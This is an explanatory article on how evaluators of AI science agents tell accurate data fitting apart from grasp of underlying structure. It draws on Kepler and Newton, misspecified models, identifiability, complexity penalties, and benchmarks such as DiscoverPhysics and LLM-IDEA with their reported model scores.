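# Telling data fitting from understanding of underlying structure in evaluations of AI agents

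## What it means to fit data and to grasp structure

An AI system can predict observations accurately while its account of what produces them is wrong. Researchers who test AI agents on scientific problems therefore distinguish between fitting data and grasping structure. Fitting data means finding a rule whose results agree with the measurements. Grasping structure means identifying the factors that produce the measurements and how those factors depend on one another. A good fit is some evidence that an agent has grasped the structure, but how much evidence depends on the test.

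The usual illustration comes from astronomy. In the first two decades of the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the square of the planet's period grows as the cube of its mean distance from the Sun. These rules let astronomers predict where Mars would be a year later far more accurately than before. In his *Principia* (1687), Isaac Newton proposed that bodies attract one another with a force that falls off as the square of the distance. This law also covers the Moon, comets and a falling apple. Given the masses and the starting positions and velocities, it covers planets of another star that nobody has yet observed. Kepler's rules do not apply to the apple. In a passage reproduced in *Kepler's Differential Equations* (2011), Einstein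 granted that they completely answer how the planets move, but he called them logically independent rules "without any inner connection".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Kepler's rules were far from established when Newton began. They worked less well for the Moon, and even for the planets they were sometimes off by a quarter of the Moon's width. Newton knew seven ways of calculating planetary orbits, all about equally accurate, so accuracy alone was not enough to choose between them. Unlike any of the seven, his force law gave the conditions under which Kepler's rules would hold exactly. They would do so only if the Sun stood still and the planets did not pull on one another. Since Jupiter and Saturn do pull on each other, an astronomer could expect deviations there and knew where to look for their cause.

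In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison to AI, using a network that predicts orbits well but yields no sensible law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) have since called a network "Keplerian" if it continues the ellipse and "Newtonian" if it computes the force.

### Numbers and form

A small law is enough to fix the vocabulary. Suppose that someone watches two bodies and proposes that they attract each other with the force

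F = k · r^(−n),

where r is the distance between them. This is a candidate law, the rule that an investigator currently proposes for how the observations arise. The letters k and n stand for parameters: numbers that the investigator can tune until the calculated motion agrees with the measured motion. Everything else about the law is its structure. It contains two bodies and no third. The force acts along the line between them, depends on their distance and on nothing else (speed and time of day make no difference), and changes with distance as a power. All of that stays put when somebody turns k from 1 to 3, or n from 2 to 1.5.

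Kepler's ellipse can be divided in the same way. If y is one over the planet's distance from the Sun and x is the cosine of its angle along the orbit, the ellipse becomes a straight line, y = a + b·x. In *Where do statistical models come from?*, a regression on Kepler's 28 data points for Mars gives a = 0.662062 and b = 0.061333. The line accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in y, although its equation contains neither a force nor a mass.

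Changing the numbers while keeping the form is parameter refinement. Structural revision replaces the form: the investigator adds a hidden body, say, or lets k rise and fall with time. Where the border runs depends a little on how one writes the law. Someone who has fixed n at 2 from the start will regard "inverse-square" as part of the form, whereas Newton treated the exponent as something to measure. He showed that for a nearly circular orbit it follows from the angle θ between the farthest and the nearest point, seen from the centre of force:

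exponent = (180/θ)² − 3.

An angle θ of 180 degrees gives an exponent of −2, the inverse-square law. But the Moon's orbit turns by about 3 degrees with each revolution, so θ is about 181.5 degrees and the exponent is about −(2 + 4/243).

Newton kept the inverse square instead of accepting the odd fraction as a better value of n. He attributed the remainder to the Sun, which a law for the Earth and the Moon alone leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the arithmetic did not quite support him, because the pull he assigned to the Sun at that point was twice the correct value. Alexis Clairaut, who took up the discrepancy about two decades after Newton's death, first concluded that the force law needed an additional term in 1/r⁴, which would have been a different kind of structural revision. He later resolved the discrepancy, and the plain inverse square survived. The same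 misfit of a few degrees could therefore be addressed in at least three ways, by tuning the exponent, adding a body or adding a term, and the misfit alone did not show which was right.

An evaluator tests a candidate law on held-out data, which are observations that were not used to tune it, because a law with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any data it was tuned on. Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and true outcomes on the held-out data, usually calculated as the mean squared distance. For N held-out positions, this is (1/N) · Σ |true position − predicted position|².

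### How an agent evaluation runs

In these evaluations, an agent is a language model that works in rounds, choosing experiments and reading the results, and submits an answer at the end. For example, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents in 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion deliberately differ from the real ones.

The evaluator first chooses a hidden law for a simulated universe. In one universe the force fades exponentially with distance, in another it periodically reverses sign, and others contain particles that the agent cannot see. The evaluator tells the agent none of this, but asks it to work out the universe's laws, warns it that they may differ from ours, and explains how to format requests for experiments.

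In each round the agent orders an experiment. It chooses test particles, sets each one's starting position, velocity and charge (the property that determines how a particle takes part in the force), and specifies when to measure them. A simulator moves the particles under the hidden law, together with whatever else the world contains, and returns their positions and velocities. In the main runs, Wiemann and colleagues add 5 percent random noise to the positions. The agent can also propose a law and request a least-squares fit, in which a routine adjusts the law's parameters to minimize the squared differences between calculated and observed motion. The agent receives the fitted values at the start of the next round and can then keep its law, change it, or order an experiment that could disprove it.

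The fitting routine thus does most of the parameter refinement by tuning the numbers in whatever law the agent supplies. It cannot add a body or a dependence on time to that law, so any change to the structure has to come from the agent.

When the rounds run out, the agent submits its final law as a short program with at most five free parameters, and an explanation in plain words. Software fits the parameters one last time to the data the agent collected, then runs the program on noise-free held-out trajectories and computes the prediction error. A second language model grades the explanation against a rubric that a human wrote for that world, which gives the explanation score.

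The amount of structure the evaluator reveals beforehand matters a good deal. Wiemann and colleagues point out that in PhysGym, an earlier set of 97 interactive physics problems, the agent is given the controllable variables by name. Gravity-Bench is limited to two bodies. An agent can do well on such problems without having to consider what else the world might contain.

### What "understanding" can mean in a test

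In one example world, two visible bodies attract each other while a third, invisible body pulls on both. An evaluator might have quite different reasons for concluding that an agent understands this world.

The agent may predict similar cases, meaning new starting positions in the region where it has already experimented. Prediction error on held-out data measures how well it does so. Or it may state the right form of the force law, for instance that the force falls off as a power of the distance rather than exponentially. It may also name the right variables, which here means realising that there is a third body.

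Form and variables are easy to confuse. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) separates them by defining a mechanism as m = (V, f), where V contains the entities with their properties and f is the activity through which they change. An agent can get either V or f wrong. It may have the correct force between the two visible bodies but omit a third body, in which case the fit will push k and n away from their true values to compensate for the missing pull. Or it may correctly suspect a third body but give the wrong dependence on distance.

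Explaining in words is another ability, and the one people find most convincing in conversation. The last ability is predicting what happens after an intervention, such as removing the invisible body or doubling the charge of a visible one. Philosophers of science have put much weight on such what-if questions. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) takes up Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's proposal that "correct what-if inferences provide a natural measure of understanding". Under this proposal, understanding is deeper when the inferences cover a wider range and are more accurate.

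In people, one of these abilities is a fair sign of the others. A student who can explain why a bridge stands can probably also say what would happen if a strut were removed. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is risky with language models, because many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each output, and the mechanisms that produce a good explanation may not be the ones that produce a good prediction. For the same reason, evaluators should not conclude too quickly from a failure that a model lacks a sound procedure, since other signals inside the model can drown it out.

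Language models can often define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models gave correct definitions 94.2 percent of the time. The models then had to classify, generate or edit examples of the concepts. The "Potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model answers wrongly after defining the concept correctly, and it was high for every model in every domain. The gap between explaining a concept and using it may well also appear in agents in simulated worlds, but the figures do not carry over to them, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and defining a known concept is easier than discovering an unknown law.

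None of these tests measures inner experience. The philosopher Carl Hempel held that understanding is subjective, a psychological by-product of scientific work, and so irrelevant to the philosophy of science. Later philosophers tied understanding to what a person can do with a theory. One of them is Henk de Regt, and according to the podcast Brain Inspired, understanding in his account requires neither subjective awareness nor that the things understood be true. Evaluators of agents can also set awareness aside, but they are stricter about truth because they wrote the hidden law themselves and can check an agent's answer against it.

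### Why the difference matters in practice

Fitted laws can fail outside the conditions in which someone fitted them, and the fit itself does not show when they will. If predictions never failed, grasping structure might matter mainly to the curious. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) describes an imagined oracle whose predictions are always true. On this view, scientists would value the oracle enormously but still not be satisfied.

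Suppose the true force between two bodies is e^(−r/5)/r², an inverse-square force with a factor that weakens it at long range. An agent that places its particles only at distances between 1 and 2 can fit the small power law F = k · r^(−n) with k = 0.837 and n = 2.3. Over that range the fitted force stays within 3 percent of the true one, a difference that noisy measurements easily hide, but at a distance of 20 it is more than 18 times the true force. Held-out data from the original range would not reveal the problem, because the fitted law is accurate there. Astronomers before Kepler had a similar problem with time instead of distance. *From Kepler to Newton* (2021) recounts from Kepler's own book that the Ptolemaic, Copernican and Tychonic systems all predicted well in the near term but drifted away from the observations over longer periods.

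Signs that a model is wrong can look like noise, as they did to Newton. He assumed that the resistance of air and water to a moving ball was a sum of separate terms, each proportional to a power of the velocity, and set out to find the exponents and coefficients by experiment. His later data, from balls falling in water and from the dome of St Paul's Cathedral, were very good, but they contained small irregularities that he dismissed as experimental error. These were in fact evidence that no sum of this kind is adequate, because resistance does not arise from separate contributions that can be added together. His model was misspecified, meaning that no choice of exponents and coefficients could have made it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the result "merely a curve-fit", and physicists did not understand the mistake until the beginning of the twentieth century.

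Anyone who relies on an AI system for an unfamiliar case faces the same risk. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, observe that people already use evidence about what machines understand to support claims about how safe and intelligent those machines are. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored 95 percent on a benchmark of diagnoses, but a model that relies on shortcuts can reach that score too. To check its record on similar patients, she would need to know which patients count as similar, and that depends on the causes of the disease, which she is asking the model about. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that one has to examine the process inside the model. Unlike the doctor, evaluators who work with simulated worlds know the true structure, so they can also choose conditions under which a model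 that had learned the wrong structure would make errors.

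## Why a good fit can leave the structure open

A power law can closely fit a force that does not follow one, as with the inverse-square force that weakened at long range. For a similar pair of laws, a calculation can show why the fit is good and how much of the error held-out data would reveal.

### Two laws that agree over a short range

Suppose that two bodies attract each other with the force

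F = e^(−r/2) / r,

which fades exponentially on top of the ordinary decline with distance. An investigator who does not know this proposes the power law F = k · r^(−n). She measures the force at r = 1 and r = 3 and tunes k and n until her law matches both values. At r = 1 the power law equals k, so k = e^(−1/2), or about 0.607. From r = 1 to r = 3 the true force falls by a factor of 3e and the power law by a factor of 3^n. Setting the two equal gives

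n = 1 + 1/ln 3 ≈ 1.91.

| Distance r | True force | Fitted power law | Fitted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.315 | 0.280 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.161 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.0744 | 0.0744 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.0164 | 0.0280 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.00067 | 0.0075 | 11.1 |

At r = 2 the power law is about 12 percent too low, which is close to its largest error between r = 1 and r = 3. At r = 10 it is about 11 times too large.

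A fitting routine with measurements from the whole range does better still. Minimizing the squared relative error between 1 and 3 gives k = 0.67 and n = 1.93, and the power law then typically misses the true force by about 4 percent. If every measurement has a random error of 10 percent, the mean squared relative error on held-out points from the same range is 0.0100 for the true law and about 0.0116 for the power law. With 20 held-out points, chance moves such an average by around 30 percent, so the 16 percent difference would be hard to distinguish from noise. Noise-free held-out data would reveal the 4 percent error, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether it came from a wrong law or from the right law with slightly wrong parameters.

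The error can also keep falling while the structure stays wrong. If the investigator starts at n = 1 and raises n, re-tuning k each time, the mean squared relative error (without noise) drops from 0.083 to 0.019 at n = 1.5, 0.003 at n = 1.8 and 0.0016 at n = 1.93. She can then add a third parameter that lets the exponent change with distance, F = k · r^(−(n + c·ln r)). The error falls below 0.00002, and the law stays within 1 percent of the true force from r = 1 to r = 3. Someone who watched only the error would see steady progress. Some of it is real, since the overestimate at r = 10 has shrunk from elevenfold to just over threefold, but none of the laws she tried contains the exponential.

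### The best wrong parameters

The fitted parameters of the power law in this example settle as data accumulate, even though the power law is misspecified. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave a general explanation of why this happens, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber.

A short derivation in Stanford lecture notes shows where they settle. Write g for the true distribution of the measurements and f_θ for the distribution that the model implies when its parameters have the values θ. Maximum likelihood chooses the θ that makes the observed data most probable. With many data this amounts to maximizing the average of log f_θ, and that average splits into two parts:

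E[log f_θ] = E[log g] − D(g, f_θ).

The first part does not depend on θ, so the routine can only reduce the second. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(g/f_θ) over the true distribution. *Model Selection* (2019) notes that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If the model is misspecified, the minimum is above zero, but the routine still moves toward it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this as convergence to the best approximation to the truth.

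More data therefore reduce the uncertainty around a wrong answer. With 10,000 measurements between r = 1 and r = 3, the investigator could report an exponent of 1.93 with an uncertainty of a few thousandths, although the true law contains no exponent with that value. White also showed that the standard statistical tests become invalid when the model is misspecified, and he derived other tests to detect misspecification. A cruder check is to fit the two halves of the range separately. Matching the force at r = 1 and r = 2 gives n = 1.72, and matching it at r = 2 and r = 3 gives n = 2.23. If the power law were true, the two values would agree. With precise enough data, the mismatch shows that the power law is wrong, but it does not identify the missing exponential.

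Bayesian updating has the same limitation in a starker form. An investigator who has listed the structures M₁ to M_m gives each a prior probability and updates it on the data D by

P(M_i | D) = P(M_i) · P(D | M_i) / Σ_j P(M_j) · P(D | M_j).

The denominator sums over the list, so the updated probabilities of the listed structures always add up to one. A structure missing from the list starts with probability zero and stays there, whatever the data. Suppose the list contains k/r, k/r² and k/r³, with equal priors, and the true force is again e^(−r/2)/r. A few dozen measurements with r between 1 and 3 would give practically all the probability to the inverse square, because the other two fit much worse. Adding an entry for "none of these" does not help much, because nobody can calculate how probable the data are under an unspecified law.

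The robot scientist Adam, built in the 2000s to study yeast genes, worked with lists of this kind. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Adam represented competing hypotheses in logic, chose experiments to tell them apart and revised their probabilities. Adam could make new discoveries this way because a good list can contain the correct hypothesis. When the list is incomplete, a machine needs to invent concepts that its designers did not specify, and King regards how to do this as an unresolved challenge.

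### When no experiment of a given kind can help

In the example of the two force laws, enough measurements between 1 and 3 would eventually favour the true law, provided that somebody proposed it. In other cases, no amount of data can settle the question. A feature of a system is identifiable if the available observations could in principle determine it. Suppose two bodies carry hidden charges s₁ and s₂, and the force between them is β · s₁ · s₂ · h(r), where β is a constant and h is some function of distance. Charges of 1 and 1 then produce the same motion as charges of 2 and 0.5. Observing this pair for longer can give a more precise value for the product β · s₁ · s₂, but it cannot reveal anything about either charge. It cannot even show that the charges exist, because a single constant in place of the product would fit the motion equally well.

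*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) tests this point in a simulated "Alien Universe", where two bodies attract each other by an inverse-square force with a short-range correction proportional to 1/r^3.5. The strength of a second, repulsive force varies periodically with distance and depends on the product of two hidden charges. That product also changes how strongly the bodies resist sideways motion. A group of language-model agents sees times, positions, velocities and masses, but never the charges. In one version, the agents study a single pair of bodies. In the other, they study a family of pairs that obey the same law with different charges, so the second force is stronger in some pairs than in others and no single constant can fit them all.

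Even the family does not determine the individual charges. Doubling every charge and dividing β by four leaves every pair's motion unchanged, so the observations fix only each pair's product β · s₁ · s₂. The family does provide evidence for a structural claim, that each body carries some property and that the product of the two bodies' values sets the strength of the force.

LLM-IDEA gives the agents a calculating engine that contains no language model. The engine calculates how much each observation predicted by the agents' current law would change if each parameter changed slightly. It arranges these sensitivities in a matrix with one column per parameter. In the example with charges of 1 and 1, the columns for s₁ and s₂ are identical, so raising one charge slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The matrix therefore has a lower rank than it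 has columns, and the engine reports the direction in which the parameters can change without affecting the predictions.

The engine then tests whether any other experiment of the same kind could detect a movement in that direction. If the law is available as a formula, the engine leaves the distances, times and starting conditions as symbols and checks whether the change in the prediction simplifies to exactly zero. If it does, and a second check on neighbouring parameter values succeeds, the engine issues a certificate. Shetty and Braga-Neto prove that the certificate guarantees that a continuum of other parameter values gives identical predictions for every experiment in the declared class. The second check is necessary because of cases like the prediction b³x² at b = 0, where a slight change in b has no first-order effect in any experiment, yet one measurement is enough to determine b.

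There are thus three possible verdicts on an agent that has stopped improving: its data already suffice and it should search for a better law, a different experiment of the same kind may help, or it needs a new kind of experiment. The last case arises with drugs taken by mouth. The concentration in the blood depends on the fraction F of the dose that the body absorbs and the volume V through which the drug spreads, but only through the ratio F/V. Shetty and Braga-Neto's engine correctly found that sampling the blood four times as often, or for three days instead of one, would not separate F from V. Injecting the drug into a vein does, because F is then 1 by definition.

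The guarantee has limits, some of which Shetty and Braga-Neto describe. It holds near the current parameter values, so it may not rule out a quite different solution elsewhere, and it depends on how well the class of experiments was declared. For simulators without a formula, the engine samples experiments, so the result is evidence rather than proof. The engine also examines the parameters of the law that the agent proposes, and a false law can have identifiable parameters. For example, two measured forces determine k and n in the table's power law, even though that law is wrong.

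In the Alien Universe, Shetty and Braga-Neto scored the agents on four successive steps: finding the inverse-square attraction, its correction, the existence of a hidden property, and the law of that property. The agents completed at least the first three steps in 8 of 8 runs with the family of systems, and in 1 of 8 runs with a single pair. But the researchers changed the prompt along with the data. In the family version, they told the agents that the systems differed in one unobserved property of each body and asked them to call it s₁ and s₂, which is most of what the third step requires. They did not mention this property in the single-pair prompt.

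The family runs also had extra tools for fitting the exponent, and a follow-up experiment tested the family and the tools separately. With the family but without the tools, the agents passed the test for the hidden property in 8 of 8 runs and the test for the correction in only 2. With the tools and a single pair, they passed the test for the hidden property in 1 of 8 runs and the test for the correction in all 8. So the tools account for the exponent, and the family together with its prompt accounts for the hidden property. It is unknown how much of the latter is due to the prompt. The runs also shared a memory of judging criteria, and one run began with a criterion about including per-body properties. Shetty and Braga-Neto conclude that the switch between the two versions works as designed and do not claim unprompted discovery.

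They put the engine to more practical use by auditing the public worlds of DiscoverPhysics. In two of these worlds, the force comes from a fractional operator with a setting α, but it is exactly a power law, proportional to r^(−(3−2α)). The agent can't distinguish the two descriptions with any experiment available to it, yet the explanation rubric gives top marks only for the fractional operator. In these two worlds, all 15 results with accurate trajectories failed the explanation grade (each result is one model's average over five runs). In the worlds where the agent could settle every graded claim with the default experiment, 5 of 9 such results failed. Without the audit, an evaluator might have taken the 15 failures as a lack of understanding.

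The comparison is less reliable than its p-value of 0.012 suggests. Eleven of the 15 come from one world, and Shetty and Braga-Neto report that that world's rubric also describes the force as decaying more slowly, although it decays faster in the simulation. A correct account of that world could have lost marks for this reason.

### Predicting from stand-ins

As with the hidden charges, scientists often cannot measure a cause directly, so they record things that go along with it. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls these things proxies and distinguishes using them to predict from identifying the mechanism behind them. His example is the theory that bad air causes disease. In the nineteenth century, foul smells, stagnant water and nearby sewers predicted outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved health. These observations were also compatible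 with germ theory, and recording more cases of the same sort might not have settled the question. Germ theory became compelling when new evidence separated the smells from exposure to particular microbes.

McCormick calls a question about a mechanism, such as what would happen after an intervention, identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions implies the same answer. By this standard, an investigator does not always need to know the true mechanism. For example, both theories of disease recommended draining the sewers, though they disagreed about water that smells clean but carries cholera.

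He also proves that the ambiguity remains in an easy case, where each group of measurements depends on one hidden cause alone and determines it completely. One can recode each hidden cause in any reversible way and get exactly the same data, with or without random noise in the measurements. But this ambiguity is milder than the one between bad air and germs, because recoding a cause is more like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit than like naming a different cause. The larger claim rests on the historical examples and on a further argument that data with very many variables fill only a thin part of the possible range, so incompatible mechanisms can agree wherever there are data.

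McCormick sees a particular danger in language models, which he expects to turn several explanations the evidence has not ruled out into one fluent story. He leaves open how often current systems do this. He asks anyone who claims a mechanism to state the assumptions that single it out, test it where the alternatives differ, or report the alternatives that remain.

### What a penalty for complexity can decide

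Statisticians have a standard remedy for laws that fit too easily, which is to charge them for their parameters. The two best-known formulas are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L,  BIC = p · ln N − 2 ln L,

where p is the number of tunable parameters, N the number of measurements and L the probability of the data under the fitted law. The law with the lowest score wins. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass close to twelve noisy points, and either formula will usually reject it in favour of a simple curve that fits nearly as well. They do this job well, and an agent that adds terms without restraint would benefit from them.

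The penalty formulas help much less in choosing between the exponential and the power law. If the investigator treats the range of the exponential as a free parameter, writing k · e^(−r/L)/r with L now a length, both laws have two parameters, so the penalties cancel and the choice depends only on the fit. With 20 measurements between r = 1 and r = 3 and 10 percent noise, the wrong law would win in roughly one data set in five. With 100 measurements it would win in about one in forty. The data can therefore distinguish the laws, but only if the investigator has included the exponential among the candidates. If the investigator considers only power laws, both candidates are wrong, and with 40 measurements both formulas will tend to favor the more elaborate one, with the drifting exponent, because its third parameter improves the fit by more than the added penalty.

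With only one pair of bodies in the Alien Universe, a penalty on the number of parameters favours the wrong structure. A law with β and the charges s₁ and s₂ fits exactly as well as a law with a single constant in their place. It has two more parameters, so its AIC is higher by 4 and it ranks below the simpler law, even though the charges exist.

Whether this counts as an error depends on what the formula is for. Drawing on Akaike's work, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity matters in curve-fitting because simpler families of curves often predict new data more accurately. This holds for new data from the same pair of bodies, where the single constant is the better choice. AIC estimates accuracy on new data generated in the same way as the old data, so it gives no assurance about a pair with different charges or about a distance of 10. BIC is meant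 to identify the true law and, under suitable conditions, does so as N grows, but only if that law is among the candidates and the data can distinguish it from the rest.

### When the fit is enough, and when it points to the structure

There is a respectable case for not worrying about structure when data are plentiful. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, make it precise with a farmer who wants to learn the effects of two fertilizers. He may try one mixture, and the harvest tells him the combined effect plus some noise. If he knows that both fertilizers work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he expects their effects to be similar, with a correlation ρ, and his best trial uses equal amounts of both. Set the noise and his initial uncertainty about each effect to a variance of 1. The trial then reduces the average variance by

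(1 + ρ)² / (2(2 + ρ)).

With ρ = 0.8 this is 0.58, while a farmer who treats the effects as unrelated can expect only 0.25. The difference is the value of the concept, and it comes from using the same field to answer a better question.

Davies and Sankar prove that this value can rise at first as the farmer runs more trials, but that it approaches zero as the number of trials grows without limit. With enough trials, he knows each effect from experience, whatever he believed at the start. Similarly, an engineer who has precise measurements of the force between two bodies at every distance she will ever need can look the force up in a table and does not need an exponential to calculate it.

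However, the theorem relies on several assumptions. The farmer can test any mixture of the fertilizers he cares about, whereas no experiment on a single pair of bodies can separate two charges that appear in the equation only as a product. Enough data can always correct his prior beliefs because they rule out no combination of effects, but the same is not true of a list of candidate structures that omits the right one. He also decides only about fertilizers he has tried, and would again need to know about nitrogen to decide about a third. Data are often scarce as well. Davies and Sankar cite their field experiment in Uganda, in which farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received data alone.

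A fit can also be the first sign of a structure that nobody has seen yet. *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (Macke, Gedon and Wahl, 2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes such a case, which the Russian news report *ИИ научился самостоятельно создавать научные модели* retells. In the early 1950s, the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley were modelling the electrical impulses of nerve cells. They found that their model reproduced their recordings accurately only if one of its variables was raised to the fourth power.

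The variable n is a number between 0 and 1 that governs the flow of potassium through the cell membrane. After a sudden change in voltage from rest, n climbs roughly as 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant, so it begins to rise at once, whereas the flow of potassium starts after a delay. Raising n to the fourth power produces such a delay. When t is a tenth of τ, n has reached 0.095 but n⁴ is only 0.00008. Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical interpretation in which a channel opens only when four charged particles have moved into place. If each particle is in place with probability n, independently of the others, the probability that all four are in place is n⁴. Decades later, biologists found that a related potassium channel consists of four identical protein parts around a central pore.

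This is a success for fitting, and a reason not to dismiss a fitted number as mere curve-fitting. The four had a meaning in terms of parts that researchers could look for. But the recordings had not shown those parts, and it took studies of the channel itself to confirm them. Newton's exponents for the resistance of air and water also fitted good data, but they did not correspond to any underlying structure.

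Macke and colleagues want AI systems to keep a set of models that fit the available data rather than choose one, according to the same news report. If all the models predict the same result for an intervention, that prediction has better support than any one model could give it. If their predictions differ, the investigator knows which experiment to do next. For the exponential and the power law, that experiment is measuring the force at r = 10, where one reading would distinguish the two even with 10 percent noise.

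## Scoring prediction and explanation separately

A law can predict accurately and still have the wrong structure, so an evaluator may want an agent to provide both a predictive law and an explanation in words of what the law describes. DiscoverPhysics, which Wiemann and colleagues released in May 2026, collects both and grades them separately. As one reason for this, they point out that physicists had derived the Lorentz transformations, which convert one observer's measurements of space and time into another's, from electromagnetic phenomena before Einstein recognised that they follow from the invariance of the speed of light. His insight didn't change the equations, so no test of their predictions could have detected it.

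### The worlds and the submission

Eleven of the 22 worlds are public, and Wiemann and colleagues keep the rest private to protect the benchmark's validity. In six of the public worlds, the agent studies two particles. One, the source, sits at the origin, and the agent launches the other from a position and at a velocity it chooses. The agent also sets two numbers, p1 and p2, without knowing what they do. In most of these worlds, p1 is the strength of the source and p2 is the inertia of the moving particle.

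*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what there is to discover in each public world. Of the six two-particle worlds, two have simple attractive forces, one proportional to 1/r and the other to 1/r². The forces in the other four are a screened force that decays exponentially, one derived from a fractional operator, one that periodically switches between attraction and repulsion, and one that changes from 1/r at long range to 1/r² at short range, as it would if space had a small extra dimension.

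The other five worlds contain more particles. In one, ten particles circle an eleventh under a fractional force. Another has 30 fixed particles in three hidden classes, one of them repulsive. A third has 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones. The last two have a heavy central body and a push from space itself, which acts in a fixed direction in one world and outward, growing with distance, in the other. In the worlds with hidden particles or classes, the agent controls only five probes, which respond to the force without exerting any. It has to infer the invisible particles from how the probes swerve.

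The agent has at most 16 rounds and may stop sooner. In the sample runs that Wiemann and colleagues show, the final fit of the submitted program's parameters uses at most four of the agent's trajectories, at five time points each, and stops after 180 seconds. The prediction score therefore depends partly on how well this fit works.

### How accurate a prediction has to be

Particles travel much farther in some worlds than in others, so Wiemann and colleagues divide each world's mean squared error by the variance of its true trajectories. Always predicting the average position gives a normalised error of about 1, and a perfect law gives 0.

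A law passes if its normalised squared error is below 0.1. Because the error is squared, the typical miss at this threshold is √0.1, or about 32 percent of the spread of the true positions, although Wiemann and colleagues describe it as a 10 percent error. The limit is generous enough that a law with a somewhat wrong structure could pass.

Averaging errors over worlds with the geometric mean keeps a very large error in one world from dominating the score, but it can also hide failures. A model that fails in half of the worlds with an error of 1 and has an error of 0.0001 in the other half still averages 0.01. Claude Opus 4.7 has an average of 0.01 and missed the threshold in 30 of its 55 attempts on the public worlds.

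### The rubric for the screened force

The rubrics for the explanation run from 0 to 10. Wiemann and colleagues print the rubric for the world with the screened force, also called a Yukawa force. In two dimensions, an ordinary attraction falls off as 1/r. The screened force is proportional to K₁(r/λ)/(2πλ), where K₁ is a Bessel function that declines exponentially at long range and λ = 2 is the screening length. The screened force is 83 percent as strong as the ordinary one at a distance of 1 and 2 percent as strong at a distance of 10.

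| Score | What the explanation must contain |
|---|---|
| 10 | The equation of a screened field, ∇²φ − φ/λ² = source, or an equivalent; exponential suppression at long range, with λ between roughly 1 and 4; the correct roles of p1 and p2 |
| 7–9 | Screening in qualitative terms, but with a detail missing or wrong, such as the value of λ or the roles of p1 and p2 |
| 4–6 | A static attraction, described as an ordinary field or a generic power law; or screening without any indication of its scale |
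| 1–3 | The wrong kind of equation, such as one for waves, or no weakening with distance |
| 0 | Nothing relevant |

An explanation needs at least 9 out of 10 points to pass. The rubric allots 7 to 9 points to an agent that describes the screening correctly but gets λ badly wrong. It does not specify what separates an 8 from a 9, so the judge must decide whether such an agent passes.

A run by DeepSeek-R1, a model outside the main comparison, shows the judge's discretion. The model proposed an attraction proportional to p1/p2 and to r^(−1.5). It got the roles of p1 and p2 right, but a power law has no screening. The judge gave 3 points, citing the missing suppression and the wrong family of equations. Yet the description of the 4 to 6 band fits this answer almost word for word, since the agent had recognised a static attraction and treated it as a generic power law. In a run on another world,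 the judge gave 5 points for what it took to be the same sort of mistake. Both scores are well below 9, so the difference didn't matter here, but a difference of a point or two could shift a model's average.

### Results for eleven models

Wiemann and colleagues gave each of eleven models five attempts at every world. To pass a world, a model must meet both thresholds in the same attempt.

| Model | Mean explanation (0 to 1) | Normalised error | Worlds passed, one attempt (%) | Worlds passed, five attempts (%) |
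|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
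| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0 | 0 |

Wiemann and colleagues conclude that better prediction does not always come with better understanding, because GPT-5.5 has the lowest error while Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest explanation score. The two leading models used their default reasoning settings, so more reasoning effort might raise their scores.

The averages alone are weak evidence for this. Each explanation score has a stated error of 0.03, so the gap of 0.02 is about half its own uncertainty, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order. The difference in prediction is much clearer, with an error between 0.001 and 0.003 for GPT-5.5 and between about 0.006 and 0.016 for Claude Opus 4.7. The averages support the conclusion that GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately but did not explain measurably better.

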